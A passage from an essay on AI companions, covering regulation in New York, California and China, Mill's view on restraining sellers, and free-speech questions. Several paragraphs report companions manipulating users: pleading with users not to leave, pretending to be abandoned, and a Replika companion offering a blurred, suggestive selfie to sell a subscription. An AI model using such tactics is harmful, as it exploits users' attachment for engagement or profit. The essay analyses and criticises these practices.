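The last assumption is that the harm falls on the buyer. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues showed that individual choices can be very misleading when this is false. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they asked more than 1,000 university students how much they would have to be paid to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake.

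| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving while other students stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The first row is the usual kind of evidence that customers value a product. The second shows that many of them used it largely because everyone else did, and would have been happier if nobody had. A student in this position is making a sensible choice by using the product, but can't get the outcome they would prefer by quitting alone.

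These students were not talking about AI companions either. Someone who leaves TikTok misses what their friends are watching, but nobody feels left out of the widow's private conversations. AI companions could create a trap only by reducing the company available to others, as in the earlier example of two friends who both withdrew and each ended up lonelier. Researchers could test for this by asking users how much they would want to be paid to give up their companions if their friends kept theirs, and how much if their friends gave theirs up too. As long as only a few per cent of adults use companions for company, most people would probably give the same answer to both questions.

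Even a real loss to other people would not entitle them to stop the widow from using the product. Her sister may miss their Thursday calls, but she would miss them just as much if the widow joined a choir that met on Thursdays, and she has no right to the widow's evenings. The loss does weaken the claim that the product concerns only the buyer and seller, and it gives the town a reason to pay for the choir.

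### Mill on the dealer

None of these limits shows that the state should stop adults from buying AI companions, but they do raise the question of what it may require of sellers. Mill discussed sellers in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he applied his principle that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. He wanted adults to be free to drink and gamble, but he was less sure about people who made their living from other people's drinking and gambling.

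John Stuart Mill observed that almost anything on sale can be used to excess, and that sellers gain from the excess. He did not think this justified banning alcohol, as Maine had done, because people who drink sensibly need someone to sell it to them. But he called the dealers' interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil", and thought it justified the state in imposing restrictions and demanding guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty.

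The state may therefore restrict a dealer in ways it may not restrict a drinker. Mill accepted licences and fixed opening hours. He opposed taxing drink purely to discourage it, and he opposed limiting the number of beerhouses just to make beer harder to get, since that would inconvenience everyone because some people would abuse easy access. He saw force in the argument that the state may protect people from persuaders who stand to profit, but he would not say whether this justified punishing the keeper of a gambling house while the gambler went free.

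Some of Mill's reasoning applies well to AI companions. Some companions plead with users who try to leave, whereas a publican's gin is the same for every customer and can't respond to them. Mill's reasoning also depends on the seller benefiting from excessive use, which varies with how the seller charges. On Mill's view, a company that earns more from longer conversations would have less cause to complain about restraints than one that charges a flat monthly fee.

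Other parts of Mill's discussion of alcohol apply poorly to AI companions. His readers could recognise a drunk, but nobody can say how many hours with a companion are too many, and in some surveys hours did not predict loneliness at all. Most of the rules he approved for pubs also concerned public order more than the customers' welfare.

Critics of this approach reply that if a seller's interest in excessive use were enough to justify regulation, the state could regulate any enjoyable product, even crosswords. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep readers up too late, and bakers are pleased when people buy a second bun. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

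Mill's argument removes one objection to a restraint, but it doesn't show that the restraint is worth having. To decide that, we should ask what it would take away from customers who are happy with the product. A novel would be worse without cliffhangers, but a companion that let the widow go to bed without pleading would be no worse for her, so a ban on pleading easily passes this test. A legal limit on warmth is harder to justify. Warmth seems to deepen attachment, but it's also what she is paying for, so the limit would restrain her as much as the company.

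### Laws that inform and laws that restrain

American legislators have mostly chosen to inform adults, while China also restricts sellers. The table shows the status of the main laws at the start of December 2026.

| Place | Status | Information for users | Restraints on sellers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 2025 | Notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | A protocol for users with suicidal thoughts | Up to $15,000 a day |
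| California | In force since January 2026 | Notice only where a reasonable person would be misled; break reminders for known minors | A protocol against self-harm content; measures against sexual material for known minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| China | In force since 15 July 2026 | Notice that it is AI; reminders every two hours; warnings about dependence | No inducing dependence, manipulating users or obstructing their exit; no virtual partners for minors | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); closure of the service |
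| United States (federal) | No companion law; bills introduced in June and July 2026 | – | Proposed for minors only | – |

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires notices for every user, but the first notice need not appear more than once a day. Someone who spent Character.AI's average of two hours a day with a companion would see that notice but never reach the reminder required after three hours. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law and fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

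The July 2025 draft of California's law, SB 243, went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the draft, *SB 243* (2025). The law the governor signed in October, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains no such duty. Legislators also dropped the three-hour reminders for adults and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some supporters, according to a later analysis by the Legislature. The widow, who has no illusions about her companion, would not even receive the notice.

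Two features of SB 243 are stronger than they look. With a few exceptions, it covers any chatbot that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a company can't escape it just by changing its marketing, as it might under Illinois' therapy law. People injured by a violation can also sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* contrasts this with New York, which relies on its attorney general. But people can sue only over breaches of the law's duties, none of which concerns dependence.

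Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises China's measures. Companies may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships, or design a service to replace social interaction. When a user asks to leave, the company must end the session, which rules out the manipulative goodbyes that auditors found in Western apps. Companies also need explicit consent to pass chats to a third party, unless the law provides otherwise, and a similar rule would have benefited Character.AI's adult users.

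In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares a draft of the Chinese measures with the New York and California laws and finds two different views of the user. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide how far a relationship goes and live with the results, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese measures, in her view, assume that users are vulnerable and also protect their ties to other people. She slightly overstates the contrast, since California's legislators did consider restraining manipulative design. Xin also told Legal Affairs Reference, in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), that China still has to find the right balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy.

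Nobody can say exactly when a companion breaks the rule against catering to someone "excessively". A $30,000 fine would matter little to ByteDance, whose Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, but an order to close the service would matter a great deal. Faced with a vague rule and a severe penalty, the largest platforms removed all user-created companions. So far, then, a restraint on sellers has worked much like a ban on buyers, the outcome that Mill's distinction should prevent. The safety assessment that companies must file also has no separate category for emotional dependence, as Just Security points out. The rule about letting people leave is a better model, because companies know how to obey it and Li Linlin could have kept her AI boyfriend under it.

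Upcoming American restrictions on manipulative design are meant to protect children. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 will ban reward loops and pretended abandonment in AI companions for minors. The New York State Senate has considered a bill against unsafe companion features for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year.

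Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, citing children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A second bill, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would ban romantic interactions with children. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies in September 2025, but almost a year later it had taken no enforcement action.

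The freedom-of-choice defence never covered children, so theirs is the easier case. But having a chatbot act abandoned works on adults too, and it is hard to see what freedom they would lose if companies had to stop doing it.

### Whose speech is it?

One possible answer is freedom of speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it.

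In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights, but she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let product-defect claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and the case was dismissed that October, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges, and the case concerned a child.

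The distinction between design and ideas would still be useful in a case about adults. A daily reward for opening the app is clearly design, and a character's opinion of a film is clearly an idea. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder to classify, because its words may also serve to keep the user in the app. A court that treated it as protected speech could strike down a ban on manipulative goodbyes.

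Figueroa makes a narrower argument. The law already holds sales talk to stricter standards than other speech, and he wants the two kept clearly separate in conversations with AI companions. He would ban undisclosed promotion there, even when the information is accurate. If someone tells a companion that she feels ugly, and it consoles her and then recommends a face cream, she can't tell that the advice is an advertisement. American regulators objected on similar grounds to Joe Camel, a cartoon that promoted cigarettes in the style of children's entertainment. European consumer law treats a hidden commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to change what people buy.

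Figueroa's clearest example comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tried Replika in its friendship mode. After three minutes and sixteen messages, the companion said it missed her and offered her a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and the app invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. A rule against disguised selling could cover a sales pitch like this, presented as a message from a friend, without limiting what companions may say about anything else.

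However, the rule would miss a good deal, including a companion's pleas for a user to stay. These promote no product, even if the company shows her another advertisement as a result. Figueroa also concedes that companion apps had not yet fully adopted advertising inside conversations, although general-purpose chatbots had begun to experiment with it. His proposal is therefore mostly a precaution, and it has little downside because few users would miss advertisements that they could not recognise.

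### What the widow agreed to

The widow's choice makes the sale legitimate and gives everyone else a strong reason not to take her companion away for her own good. It also justifies the companion's patience and constant availability, which she signed up for, even if these make her fonder of it than her family would like.

A user's consent can permit a purchase, but it does not cover what she had no chance to accept or refuse. If she agreed to pay for company in the evenings, the firm cannot infer that she also agreed to let it test which farewells would keep her awake. Her renewal a year later is weaker evidence of consent than her first payment, because by then the design has had a year to influence her, and consent that the design helped to shape does not justify the design.

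Many users seem to see no conflict between wanting AI companions to stay legal and wanting them regulated. Eom and colleagues interviewed members of enthusiast forums, who had good reason to fear that regulators would take their companions away. They rejected prohibition, but they also rejected deregulation.
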